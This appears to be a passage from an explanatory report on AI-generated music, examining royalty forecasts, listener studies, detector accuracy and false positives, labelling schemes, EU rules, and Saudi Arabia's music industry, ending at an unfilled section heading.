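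The consultancy Goldmedia reached a similar estimate in a study commissioned by GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, which put 27 per cent of creators' revenue at risk. Collecting societies paid for both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Deezer cites CISAC's forecast in its announcements about AI music, but it took part in that study, so this isn't independent support either.

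### What creators actually earned in 2025

The total income of songwriters and composers has not yet visibly fallen. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that CISAC's members collected a record €15.5 billion in 2025 for creators of all kinds, most of it for music. That was 11.3 per cent more than in 2024, but about 52 per cent of the increase came from including a new member, the American Mechanical Licensing Collective. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4 per cent, compared with more than 6 per cent in 2024 and more than 7 per cent in 2023. Record companies did slightly better, growing by 6.4 per cent in 2025.

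These totals are compatible with the forecast, which compares future income with what it would be without AI. Income could grow every year and still be below that level. The slight slowdown in the growth of creators' income could mean that AI has begun to take some of it, but it could just as easily have other causes.

Music income from television and radio fell by about 3 per cent in 2025, to €3.31 billion. AI-generated background music may have contributed, but broadcasters have been losing viewers and advertisers to the internet for years. Income from live and background music rose by 7.7 per cent, to €3.87 billion, but that category includes concerts as well as music played in shops and cafés, so a busy year for touring could hide a fall in what shops and cafés paid.

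## Whether listeners can tell, and whether they care

How much human musicians lose to AI tracks depends partly on how listeners respond. People may be unable to hear that a track is AI-generated but value it less once they are told. They may also say in a survey that they dislike AI music but leave it playing anyway. Whether people can identify AI music, how much they value it and whether they keep listening are separate questions that each need their own evidence. The best-known statistic on the subject addresses only the first.

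### The 97 per cent

In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos ran an online survey for Deezer. According to Wendel, it questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants first heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and had to identify the AI-generated ones. Deezer announced that 97 per cent of participants failed.

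The tracks were all rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants passed only if they classified all three tracks correctly, so someone who got two right still failed.

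Each of the three tracks could be human or AI-generated, so there were eight possible answers, only one of them correct. A person who tossed a coin for each track would pass one time in eight. If all 9,000 participants had done that, about 1,125 would have passed and the other 87.5 per cent would have failed.

The 97 per cent is the share of listeners who misjudged at least one of the three tracks, not the share of guesses that were wrong. Deezer's announcement gives no score for each track, so the share of correct guesses could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if everyone who failed got all three wrong, to about 68 per cent, if they all got two right.

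Still, only about 270 people passed, far fewer than would have passed by guessing at random. One reason may be that many participants assumed a track was made by humans unless it sounded odd, and anyone who called all three tracks human failed. A "don't know" option, if the form had one, would also have lowered the pass rate.

O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, about as many as chance predicts, and 43 per cent of the individual guesses were correct. Ten people are too few to establish a rate, but some who answered wrongly had evidently heard the difference. Several said that one song was so obviously AI that they took it for a trap and answered that it was real.

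The survey therefore shows that hardly anyone classified all three of these rock clips correctly. CBS News' headline, *People can't tell AI-generated music from real thing anymore, survey shows*, implies much more. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reported that "only 3%" of listeners could tell the difference, which counts someone who classified two of the three clips correctly as unable to tell.

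### Listening tests with more songs

In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more informative test at a Brazilian university. They took AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit and paired each with a human recording from a collection that predates Suno. Some pairs were random. For the others, software found similar-sounding songs in the same genre, and the researchers chose the closest matches.

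Each participant judged four pairs, then a fifth that checked whether they were paying attention. The fifth pair was the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose lyrics said that it was not human. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before.

When participants picked one song in a random pair as the AI one, they were right 53 per cent of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. In pairs of similar songs they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when the songs had lyrics. The improvement makes sense because a metal track and a pop song differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which differences matter, while two similar songs have fewer irrelevant differences.

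These percentages exclude the 43 per cent of answers in which participants said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. All of these counted as wrong, because every pair contained exactly one AI song. With them included, participants got only 34 per cent of the pairs right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among the five options.

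A person listening to a playlist has a harder task still, since nobody supplies a matching human song for comparison.

Participants' comments were mostly about voices and lyrics, such as robotic singing, odd pronunciation, a noise at the end of each word, or lyrics that made no sense. Comments about the voice, the sound or the production were more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Older participants did worse.

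However, people's explanations of what they heard are not always reliable. In *AI Performer Bias*, Ansani and colleagues (2024) told listeners that piano performances were by a pianist or by an AI, and the listeners described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that did not exist. Some of the robotic voices in the Brazilian comments may also have been imaginary, but mentions of them were linked to correct answers, which suggests that others were real.

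For *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) generated 76 instrumental clips with Suno and another music generator, Stable Audio, and recruited 178 people. They told one group that the clips were a mixture of human and AI music, although all were AI-generated. This group rated each clip from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Suno's clips averaged 3.64, slightly on the human side of the midpoint, and Stable Audio's averaged 2.88. Swing seemed the most human of the 15 styles and dubstep the least.

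The more human people thought a clip was, the more they tended to like it, with a strong correlation of 0.78. Human-sounding music may be more enjoyable, or people may assume that a person made whatever they enjoy. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Both teams used music from older versions of Suno. The Reddit songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and the instrumental clips came from version 3.5. Suno improved its vocals in version 5 and has since released version 6. If voices were among the best clues, listeners would probably find today's songs harder to identify.

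### The same music with a different label

Researchers can test whether people care who made a song by playing the same music with different labels. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 Americans. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey, and the other four were imitations by a program called AIVA. While each clip played, the screen named the composer as "Human" or "AI", and half the time this was false.

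Listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the clips labelled as human-made and 50 per cent of those labelled as AI-made. They also rated how absorbing the story was on a six-point scale, averaging 3.42 for the human label and 3.23 for the AI label. The difference in ratings was small, at 0.17 of a standard deviation. Who had actually composed the clip made no clear difference, so some listeners got less out of Mozart's music because they believed an AI had composed it.

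Stammer and colleagues found a larger gap at first. Besides the group that guessed, one group believed the clips were AI-generated and another believed they came from film soundtracks. On a five-point scale of liking, the AI group rated the clips 2.88 on average and the soundtrack group rated them 3.18. After the researchers adjusted for each listener's personality, musical habits and attitude to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range for the adjusted gap was from just below zero to 0.43, so the label may have had no effect or quite a noticeable one.

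The "soundtrack" label is also an imperfect substitute for a "human" label, because picturing a film may itself make music more enjoyable. The choice of generator had nearly three times the adjusted effect of the label, with listeners rating Suno's clips 0.59 points above Stable Audio's.

In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) asked German-speaking listeners what they would pay for songs. Their largest experiment had 1,248 participants, all regular listeners to pop or electronic dance music. Those who didn't know how the songs were made slightly preferred the AI ones but would pay the same for both kinds. Telling listeners that AI was involved reduced both their wish to hear a song again and what they would pay for it.

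The title of the economists' own summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), overstates what was a slight preference. The summary adds that pop listeners accounted for most of the effect of telling people the music was AI. In an earlier experiment with 425 people and only electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings.

Other findings about genre are inconsistent. An American study that Stammer and colleagues describe found that an AI label hurt ratings of classical excerpts but not electronic music, while their own experiment showed no difference between genres. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that listeners in Singapore rated AI-generated pop songs higher for happiness, interest, awe and energy when they believed AI had composed them. That is nearly the reverse of the German result for pop. The countries, songs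 and questions all differed, so it is hard to say why.

On balance, an AI label seems to put people off a little, but the effect doesn't appear everywhere or in everyone. Individual attitudes matter considerably. In Stammer's experiment, people who approved of AI in general liked the clips more, even when they had been led to think the clips were soundtracks.

### Enjoying a song and playing it again

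Dislike of AI music may also be strongest before people hear any. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes three experiments by Andrew Edelblum, who teaches marketing there, and the undergraduate Joshua Poe. Asked in general terms, 88 per cent of people said they preferred human-made music. But within 60 seconds of hearing an AI-generated song, they rated it as highly when it was labelled AI-made as when it was labelled human-made.

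They were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it. *Liking Without Endorsing* gives relistening and sharing as examples of endorsement in its abstract. Poe suggests that people like AI music but "don't want to be seen liking it". That could account for the reluctance to share, but it explains relistening less easily, because people can replay a song privately through headphones. Some participants may have enjoyed the song but felt they shouldn't encourage it.

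One participant in Stammer's study thought AI music "undermines and abuses artists", and another complained that developers had used musicians' work without consent. A better-sounding song would not satisfy these listeners, though a properly licensed generator might satisfy the second. A third participant didn't mind artificial music as long as it sounded good.

### Falling interest among the young

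Schomer (2026), in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV 2026*, reports on Luminate's regular surveys of Americans, which ask how interested they would be in listening to music "if they knew it was produced using generative AI". The percentage who would be more interested minus the percentage who would be less interested fell from −13 in May 2025 to −20 in November. Among Gen Z and Gen Alpha respondents, aged 13 to about 28, it fell from −6 to −16.

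The score is the percentage of people who say that knowing about the AI would make them more interested, minus the percentage who say it would make them less interested. A score of −20 therefore does not mean that interest has dropped by a fifth or that people refuse to listen. In September, 24 per cent said more interested and 44 per cent said less, according to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music*. That gives −20, the same score as in November, so the whole decline had happened by September.

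The overall fall is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of about 1,700 people. The figures for young people are less certain because each comes from a sample of fewer than 500. Their ten-point fall has a roughly calculated margin of error of about ten points. But Luminate also asked music listeners how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI, and young people became less comfortable with every one. The table gives the percentage who were comfortable minus the percentage who were uncomfortable.

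| What AI would create | All ages, May 2025 | All ages, November 2025 | Gen Alpha and Gen Z, May 2025 | Gen Alpha and Gen Z, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentals | −4 | −13 | +6 | −12 |
| Lyrics | −11 | −19 | −2 | −18 |
| A new song composed by AI | −13 | −22 | −7 | −21 |
| A new song performed by an AI voice | −17 | −25 | −8 | −23 |
| A new song in the style of a human artist | −16 | −27 | −6 | −27 |

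Young Americans seem to have become less keen on AI music during 2025. Their interest score in November was still higher than the average for all ages, though, and older people remained the most negative.

In a November survey, 24 per cent of music listeners were comfortable with new songs composed by AI, 30 per cent were indifferent and 46 per cent were uncomfortable. Schomer suggests that growing awareness of "slop" and musicians' campaigns damaged opinion of AI music. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

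Michigan Public headlined its report on the survey with the claim that listeners like AI music "less and less". But Luminate asked people about interest and comfort without playing them any songs. The Dayton experiments are a reason not to assume that people who express less interest also enjoy the music less when they hear it.

### What people actually play

While stated interest was falling, some AI acts were finding large audiences. Schomer lists 14 of them, with their American streams up to 26 February 2026. Xania Monet, whose first song came out in August 2025, had 117 million. Breaking Rust had 71 million after starting in October. The Velvet Sundown, probably the most discussed of them, had 4.4 million. Together the 14 acts had about 522 million streams, including videos.

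Many people can dislike AI music while a smaller group plays a lot of it, so the evidence conflicts less than it seems to. If a quarter of Americans are comfortable with songs composed by AI, these acts have more than enough potential fans. Schomer says their streaming is roughly in line with that of typical emerging artists, and AI tracks remain a very small share of listening on the services that report it.

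People also can't act on a preference if they don't know what they are hearing. In the Deezer survey, 58 per cent of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, 25 per cent were unsure, and the remaining 17 per cent thought it had. Yet more than half of the people who moved to Deezer in October 2026 brought playlists containing at least one fully AI-generated track. This was a different group of people, a year after the survey, but many listeners have probably saved an AI song without realising it.

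In a Morgan Stanley survey reported by AI Musicpreneur, 60 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they listened to AI music, for about three hours a week. Self-reports like these are doubtful because listeners may mistake AI songs for human ones, or human songs for AI. The survey still suggests where people hear AI music. The main sources were YouTube and TikTok, and figures from Deezer or Spotify would miss that listening.

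People also cannot reliably predict what they would do. In the Deezer survey, 66 per cent of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40 per cent said they would skip it without listening. These add up to 106 per cent, so at least 6 per cent said both.

Another 45 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter AI music out. Deezer now offers a filter, so the number of people who switch it on would be a better measure of how much they care. A streaming service could learn more by showing AI labels to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half skipped or replayed the same songs. No service appears to have published such an experiment.

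### What a blind test leaves open

Many listeners care how a track was made, contrary to Gawdat's claim that nobody does. The German participants offered less money for songs after learning that AI was involved, and 80 per cent of people in the Deezer survey wanted fully AI-generated music to be labelled. He may be nearly right about dance music, since the AI label made no difference in the German experiment on that genre.

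Gawdat could instead argue that people *shouldn't* care, and that someone who enjoys Mozart less under an AI label is prejudiced, because the notes are the same. Lurelin could reply that the listener has lost something real, the sense that a person is telling them something. Wu and Holmes found some support for Lurelin's view. Listeners thought AI-labelled music was meant to express less, and those who perceived less intention also imagined fewer stories. But listeners still imagined stories for half the clips they thought AI had composed, so music can evidently seem meaningful to people who don't think a human composed it.

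A blind test cannot settle whether the life behind a song matters to listeners, because they aren't told who made the song. That life may matter to them even if they can't hear it in the music. If listeners failed to tell AI songs from human ones, that would refute only the stronger claim that suffering always leaves an audible trace.

Perfect scores wouldn't prove Lurelin right either. A listener who spots an AI song by the noise at the end of each word has noticed a fault in the software that the next version may not have. If the fault were fixed, the listener could no longer tell that way, even though the song would be no closer to anyone's experience.

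## Whether AI music can be detected and labelled fairly

Most listeners cannot reliably identify AI music by ear, but software can find traces in the sound that people don't notice. Deezer uses such software to label fully AI-generated tracks and says it is 99.8 per cent accurate. Even at that rate, the software could harm many musicians, depending on which mistakes it makes and what happens to the tracks it flags.

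### The trace a generator leaves

CD-quality audio stores 44,100 values per second for each channel. Most music generators work with a far more compact version of the music, which a component called a decoder expands into sound in stages. Each stage multiplies the number of values per second.

Each stage fills in new values at regular intervals, which adds faint, narrow peaks to the sound at evenly spaced frequencies. For example, a stage that turns 4,000 values a second into 32,000 can leave peaks at 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 hertz.

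Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that several stages together produce a more complex set of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. When researchers at Deezer trained one design on different music collections, the peaks stayed in the same places.

The trace can therefore help to identify the generator, but it can't show who wrote the lyrics or whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

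One of Deezer's published methods finds the peaks like this:

1. The software measures the energy at each frequency and averages it over the track. Notes come and go while the peaks stay put, so averaging makes the peaks stand out.
2. It subtracts the smooth background, leaving only the narrow peaks.
3. It keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, where the peaks are most useful.
4. A classifier, which is a statistical model trained on examples of human and AI music, gives each frequency a weight and adds up the result. If the total is high enough, the software flags the track.

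If the human music used to train a classifier were mostly classical and the AI music mostly pop, the classifier might just learn to recognise classical music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) avoided this by taking 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, and passing each through nine versions of the encoders and decoders that generators use. That gave them human and artificial copies of the same music in the same file format.

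Their best classifier correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the test recordings and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of the real ones. It also recognised 99.9 per cent of 2,500 snippets from Meta's generator MusicGen. This second test was easy because the snippets came from only 50 tracks and the classifier had already trained on MusicGen's type of decoder.

### Where accuracy falls

A detector can miss music from a generator it was not trained on. When Afchar and colleagues trained their classifier on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually detected almost none of the AI music. It seemed to classify any recording without a trace it had learned to detect as human-made.

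Developers can fix this by retraining the detector, which took Dugelay and colleagues less than five minutes on a home computer's graphics card. But retraining requires examples from the new generator, so its earliest tracks may go undetected. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports progress towards detecting music from generators for which the company has no examples.

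Editing a recording can also weaken the trace or move it. After one common type of edit, Afchar's classifier caught fewer than 4 per cent of the AI tracks from some decoders, but it still recognised more than 99 per cent of human recordings as human.

Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector to withstand a similar edit, which many people make for artistic reasons. It scored 0.986 on edited tracks from Suno's version 5, on a measure that combines missed AI tracks and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. An older Deezer method, retrained on edited tracks, scored 0.675. The researchers did not test several other common edits.

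Human recordings that differ from a detector's training examples are a more serious problem for musicians. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks. Five scored at least 99.5 per cent in the main test. The researchers then used 8,672 recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, all of which they took to be human, to test the detectors they had trained. Four of the five wrongly flagged more than 40 per cent of the recordings as AI-generated.

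Those four had probably learned to recognise something about the files in the main test that had little to do with AI. The version of Deezer's method tested did much better, but it still wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the old recordings. The tests used ten-second excerpts, and detectors generally do better with longer ones.

Commercial products also varied widely in accuracy. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9 per cent of the AI tracks and, judging by its other scores, wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the human ones. Resemble AI, a company known mainly for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8 per cent of the human tracks.

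*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested a public research version of Deezer's detector on two sets of music made by humans. The detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of tracks from the Free Music Archive, but 21 per cent of a small set from the web that was chosen to be difficult. Oh notes that Deezer uses a different detector on its own service.

### Tracks with both human and AI parts

Most detectors classify a song as either human or AI, and neither label fits a song that is partly each. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, mixed real and artificial parts of 150 songs. They made the artificial parts by passing real ones through an AI encoder and decoder, so the results might differ for parts created by an AI music generator.

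With the voice and backing at their original levels, the detector flagged 99 per cent of tracks with a real singer and AI-generated backing as fully generated, but only 55 per cent of those with an AI-generated singer and real backing. This is probably because drums and cymbals dominate the high frequencies that the detector checks for peaks, while a singer is often silent.

Separating the voice from the backing before checking it made little difference. The separation software left traces of the artificial backing in the voice, and the detector flagged 95 per cent of the real singers. The researchers got better results by estimating how loud each part was at each moment and comparing that with the detector's score for the whole mix.

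This matters to someone like Huda, the imaginary singer who used stem separation to rescue a phone recording. The separation software contains its own decoder, which might leave similar traces. In one example the researchers examined, the detector's score fell back to zero when the artificial part stopped, so separation alone didn't trigger it, but one example is not enough to reassure every musician who uses such software.

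In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of a recording's energy comes from AI-generated parts. They first tested an ordinary detector on mixtures of human and AI-generated parts. Its typical score stayed near 0.05 until the AI-generated parts supplied half the energy, then rose to about 0.97 when they supplied more than nine-tenths. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that a track is 10 per cent AI.

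A model they trained to estimate the share directly was wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average. Drums and guitar were the easiest parts to detect, and the ordinary detector mostly missed bass. If Huda generated only a bass line, that detector would probably classify her song as human-made, whereas Rigaud's flags nearly any song with a generated backing. The two teams used different detection methods, so a musician's result may depend on which one a service uses.

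### How many musicians a detector would wrongly flag

Suppose that 100,000 tracks arrive each day, half of them are AI-generated, and a detector is right 99.8 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of the 50,000 human tracks, which is 100 a day or 36,500 a year. It will also miss 100 AI tracks a day.

All three inputs are assumptions. The first is Spotify's rough figure for its uploads, and the second is close to the share that Deezer reports for its own. The third is the most doubtful, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between human and AI tracks. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks but wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, it would miss about 100 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than five human ones.

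The next table keeps the 50,000 human tracks and changes only the error rate.

| Human tracks wrongly flagged | Source of the rate | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | Deezer, for the detector it uses | Under 5 |
| 0.2% | The assumption that 99.8% applies to both kinds | 100 |
| 0.3% | Afchar and colleagues' original test | 150 |
| 2% | Oh, Free Music Archive tracks | 1,000 |
| 5.6% | Liu and colleagues, uploads from before 2010 | 2,800 |
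| 21% | Oh, deliberately difficult tracks | About 10,500 |

The last four rates come from research versions, so they don't disprove Deezer's claim. Deezer could support its claim by testing about 30,000 human tracks without a false alarm, and it has millions of old recordings to choose from. But those recordings were made without the AI tools that human musicians use now, and songs made with those tools may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged as AI.

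The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI music is. In the example, the detector flags 50,000 tracks a day and only 100 of them are human. If only 1 per cent of uploads were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 998 AI tracks and 198 human ones, so about one flag in six would be wrong. A detector that works well on new uploads, many of which are AI-generated, could be much less reliable on a small label's catalogue that contains few AI tracks.

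The errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. If a producer's equipment leaves a trace in the audio that resembles an AI generator's, the detector may flag every song she makes. Deezer labels whole albums to reduce mistakes, presumably because several tracks provide more evidence than one. That helps less with musicians who release only singles.

### What artists declare

Services can also ask musicians how they made a song. Their answers usually reach the service in a format set by DDEX, a standards organisation. DDEX says its release messages carry recording information from record companies and distributors to streaming services. Dynamoi's *DDEX AI Disclosure on Spotify* lists five kinds of AI use that artists can declare: vocals, instruments, composition, post-production and lyrics.

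A distributor's form may be simpler than that. LabelGrid's *Track metadata* asks whether AI created "None, Some, or All" of the audio. Interspace Music, a distributor with an interest in making the claim, says in *Spotify AI Credits Went Live. Disclosure Only Travels Through Your Distributor* that the AI field is blank for most music because many distributors don't send the information.

On 10 July 2026, IFPI, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, and several other bodies proposed two voluntary labels. Smithsonian Magazine compares them to the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines them as follows:

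- **AI-Generated:** generative AI produced all of the recording's creative elements or the primary portion of them. Scorpio (2026), in *Music Industry Unveils Unified System For Labeling AI-Generated Songs*, gives an AI lead vocal or instrumental performance as an example.
- **AI-Assisted:** people made most of the recording and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but AI supplied some expressive elements.

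The first label would apply to fully AI-generated tracks and also to tracks with an AI voice over a human band. Neither label covers lyrics or composition.

Apple introduced tags for AI use in artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos in March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Labels and distributors could choose whether to apply them. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that on 20 August Apple made the tags compulsory wherever AI created "a material portion" of the content. Apple planned to show listeners a "Made With AI" label later in the year, but The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* notes that the company gave no date.

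YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content since 2024 and can add a label itself. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* found such a label in the small print of videos by Qajar Jazz, a channel that publishes hours of Iranian-style jazz a week. It was unclear whether the channel or YouTube had added it. It is also unclear how consistently these labels reach users of the separate YouTube Music app.

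### Who declares, who checks and what a label costs

| System | Who declares | Who checks | What a label costs the artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDEX disclosure on Spotify (AI Credits) | The artist, through a distributor | Nobody routinely | Spotify promises not to down-rank a track for disclosure |
| IFPI, RIAA and Recording Academy labels | Voluntary, with details left to services and distributors | The announcement names no checker | No direct penalty |
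| Apple Music | The label or distributor, compulsorily | Apple relies on the provider but appears to have some means of detection | A visible label, but no ban |
| Deezer | Nobody | Deezer's software | A visible tag and no recommendations, with deletion in some cases |
| YouTube and YouTube Music | The uploader | YouTube can add a label | A note that viewers may not notice |

Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content* reported in March that Apple had no apparent way of enforcing its tags. Apple has since said that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads. It could hardly have learned that from tags that were optional at the time, so it must have another way of identifying AI-generated music.

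Uploaders can disclose things that no detector finds in the audio, such as who wrote the lyrics, but disclosure depends on their honesty. A detector can flag AI use that they don't disclose, but it can't show whether a false declaration was a mistake or a lie. A service could ask every uploader for a declaration and examine the cases where the detector's result contradicts it.

That would still require a common vocabulary. Suppose Huda sings her own song over a backing track from a generator. She would declare the instruments under DDEX and choose "Some" on LabelGrid's form. Under the IFPI definitions she couldn't use "AI-Assisted", because no one played the primary instruments, so her song would presumably count as "AI-Generated" despite her singing. Apple would probably require "Made With AI", and a detector like Rigaud's would flag the whole song as generated.

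artist.tools' *My track is flagged as AI-generated* shows how such distinctions can disappear. The site copies streaming services' flags into a single "Possibly AI" badge, which covers everything from AI mastering to fully AI-generated tracks. Venable, the law firm, makes the same general point, that terms such as "AI-assisted" need to keep their meaning as they pass between companies.

### What EU law requires

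The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the companies that supply generators. Article 50 requires them to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, which should include much mixing and mastering software.

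The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Sound Credit, which sells software for music credits. Generators already on the market may have longer, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving them until February 2027 to add the marking.

Listeners can't see a machine-readable mark, and Article 50 doesn't require a streaming service to look for the mark or display it. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, meaning synthetic material that resembles real people or things and could pass as authentic. That covers a convincing voice clone of a living singer, though in artistic works the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. An invented singer such as Xania Monet probably falls outside the definition.

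According to 404 Media, Suno and Udio already put inaudible watermarks in their output. A watermark is a deliberate signal, so it should cause fewer false alarms than a search for accidental traces. Watermarks won't help detect music from a generator whose developer leaves them out, and Afchar and colleagues warn that watermarking is "far from flawless".

### Accusations against musicians

The independent artist JKLN says she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed her song "I Need U" herself. Her distributor, Ditto Music, flagged it as AI-generated and withdrew it from services including Apple Music and TikTok, according to Wieduwilt, in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music*. Spotify kept the song. The case shows that a musician can lose access to several services through one company's decision, but it doesn't prove that the detector was wrong, because the account relies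 on JKLN's own posts.

A denial is weak evidence by itself. Slime Dot, the avatar who won two AI music awards, denied being an AI artist in an interview with GQ in May 2026. GQ presented the interview as a rebuttal of the rumours but later had to add a note conceding that she was an AI avatar.

Musicians who deny using AI can support their claim with drafts and separate recordings of each part. This evidence is getting weaker because, as Rigaud and colleagues note, newer AI services can produce individual parts of an arrangement.

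Other disputes are about definitions. Sweden's official chart excluded Jacub's folk-pop hit, although its makers said that human songwriters and producers had made it. Piracy Monitor's *Sweden's music charts banned an AI-created song* quotes the song's publisher as acknowledging that AI had generated the voice and parts of the music. The chart was right that the song used AI, but Jacub's team could reasonably object to a description that left out their work.

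Volunteers have begun to identify AI acts that Spotify does not label. Graeme Fulton runs SoullessMusic, a database of suspected AI artists. He uses open-source detectors, searches each track's metadata for signs of a generator, and checks whether the artist has a Wikipedia entry. Users can suggest tracks, which he reviews by hand. He also treats rapid releases as a warning sign, which could count against a prolific human artist.

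Fulton told 404 Media that false positives are "going to happen". One of his sources is SONICS, a research project with its own detector. Given one AI track and one human track in Oh's test, the detector gave the AI track the higher score only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Fulton's other checks may correct some of these errors, but readers of his database can't easily tell how often.

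SlopTracker, a similar site, lets people check a track by uploading it or pasting a link. It rated Slime Dot's song "Fully" 95 per cent likely to have come from Suno. Such a score can be read as a literal probability only if the site has checked that about 95 in 100 tracks with that score are AI-generated.

### Who pays for each mistake

Suppose a detector misses an AI track that real people play 30,000 times. At a third of a cent per play, the track takes about $100 from the royalty pool, and the loss is spread so thinly that no musician notices. If a service wrongly removes a human song that would have had 30,000 plays, one musician loses the whole $100. She may also lose the trust of listeners who believe she lied.

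Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work for Deezer, call false positives an "asymmetric threat" for this reason. They want people to review cases and treat the detector's score as only one piece of evidence. But if a detector flags 50,000 tracks a day and each review takes five minutes, a service would need about 520 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the flags that musicians contest is more realistic, but it only works if the service tells musicians about the flags and answers them quickly. Spotify promises notice and an appeal for its AI Persona badge. Deezer also accepts appeals, according to a user's post on Elektrine.

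Deezer stops recommending tracks it has flagged as AI-generated and deletes those that go unplayed for six months. A wrongly flagged song by a little-known musician could therefore be deleted because the flag had kept listeners from finding it.

The same error can spread beyond Deezer. The company sells its detector to distributors, collecting societies and other streaming services, according to Deezer's *Detect AI music*. Billboard uses it to identify AI songs on its charts. In June 2026, Deezer launched a free checker for playlists from 20 music platforms. If several companies rely on one detector, their agreement that a song is AI-generated is not independent evidence, and the musician may have to appeal to each company.

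A service can reduce the harm from false accusations by requiring more certainty to delete a track than to label it. It can also skip scanning recordings it received before music generators became widely available. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human recordings, checking 100 million of them (an invented number) would lead to 10,000 false accusations. The service could clear the older recordings using its delivery records alone.

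## What is different for Saudi and Arabic music

Most of the research on royalties, listeners and detectors comes from Europe and the Americas. Saudi Arabia's music industry is much younger, and the state is helping to build it. Arabic music also uses notes that a piano cannot play. Saudi musicians therefore have some reasons to worry about AI that a country singer in Nashville doesn't, but fewer reasons to worry about streaming income.

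### A small industry with state support

Public concerts were rare in Saudi Arabia for decades, until the government began to permit and promote them around 2017. WIPO says government programmes are now putting billions of dollars into the creative economies of countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Music Commission, the Saudi government body for the sector, plans to offer music lessons in every school and kindergarten and to open new teaching centres in Riyadh, Jeddah and Al-Khobar, according to Ajel.

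The industry is growing quickly from a low base. Interspace Music's *Saudi Arabia Gets Its First Neighbouring Rights Law on August 12* (2026) reports that Saudi artists generated SR13 million (about $3.5 million) in Spotify royalties in 2024, 76 per cent more than in 2023. Over 90 per cent of those royalties came from listeners abroad. Recorded music revenue in the Middle East and North Africa rose by 22.8 per cent in 2024 and, according to IFPI (2026), by another 15.2 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of that revenue came from streaming.

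A study the Music Commission published in September 2025 projects that recorded music in Saudi Arabia could bring in $500 million within ten years. That figure would include what Saudis spend on listening to foreign artists, so it isn't comparable with the $3.5 million that Saudi artists earned worldwide from one service.

On Deezer, real plays of AI tracks seem to account for about 0.3 per cent of the royalty pool. If Saudi artists lost the same share of their Spotify royalties, together they would lose about $10,000 a year, which is very little for an industry growing by 76 per cent. AI seems more likely to affect how new Saudi musicians learn and what their music sounds like.

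### MDLBEAST Records and MusiqAI

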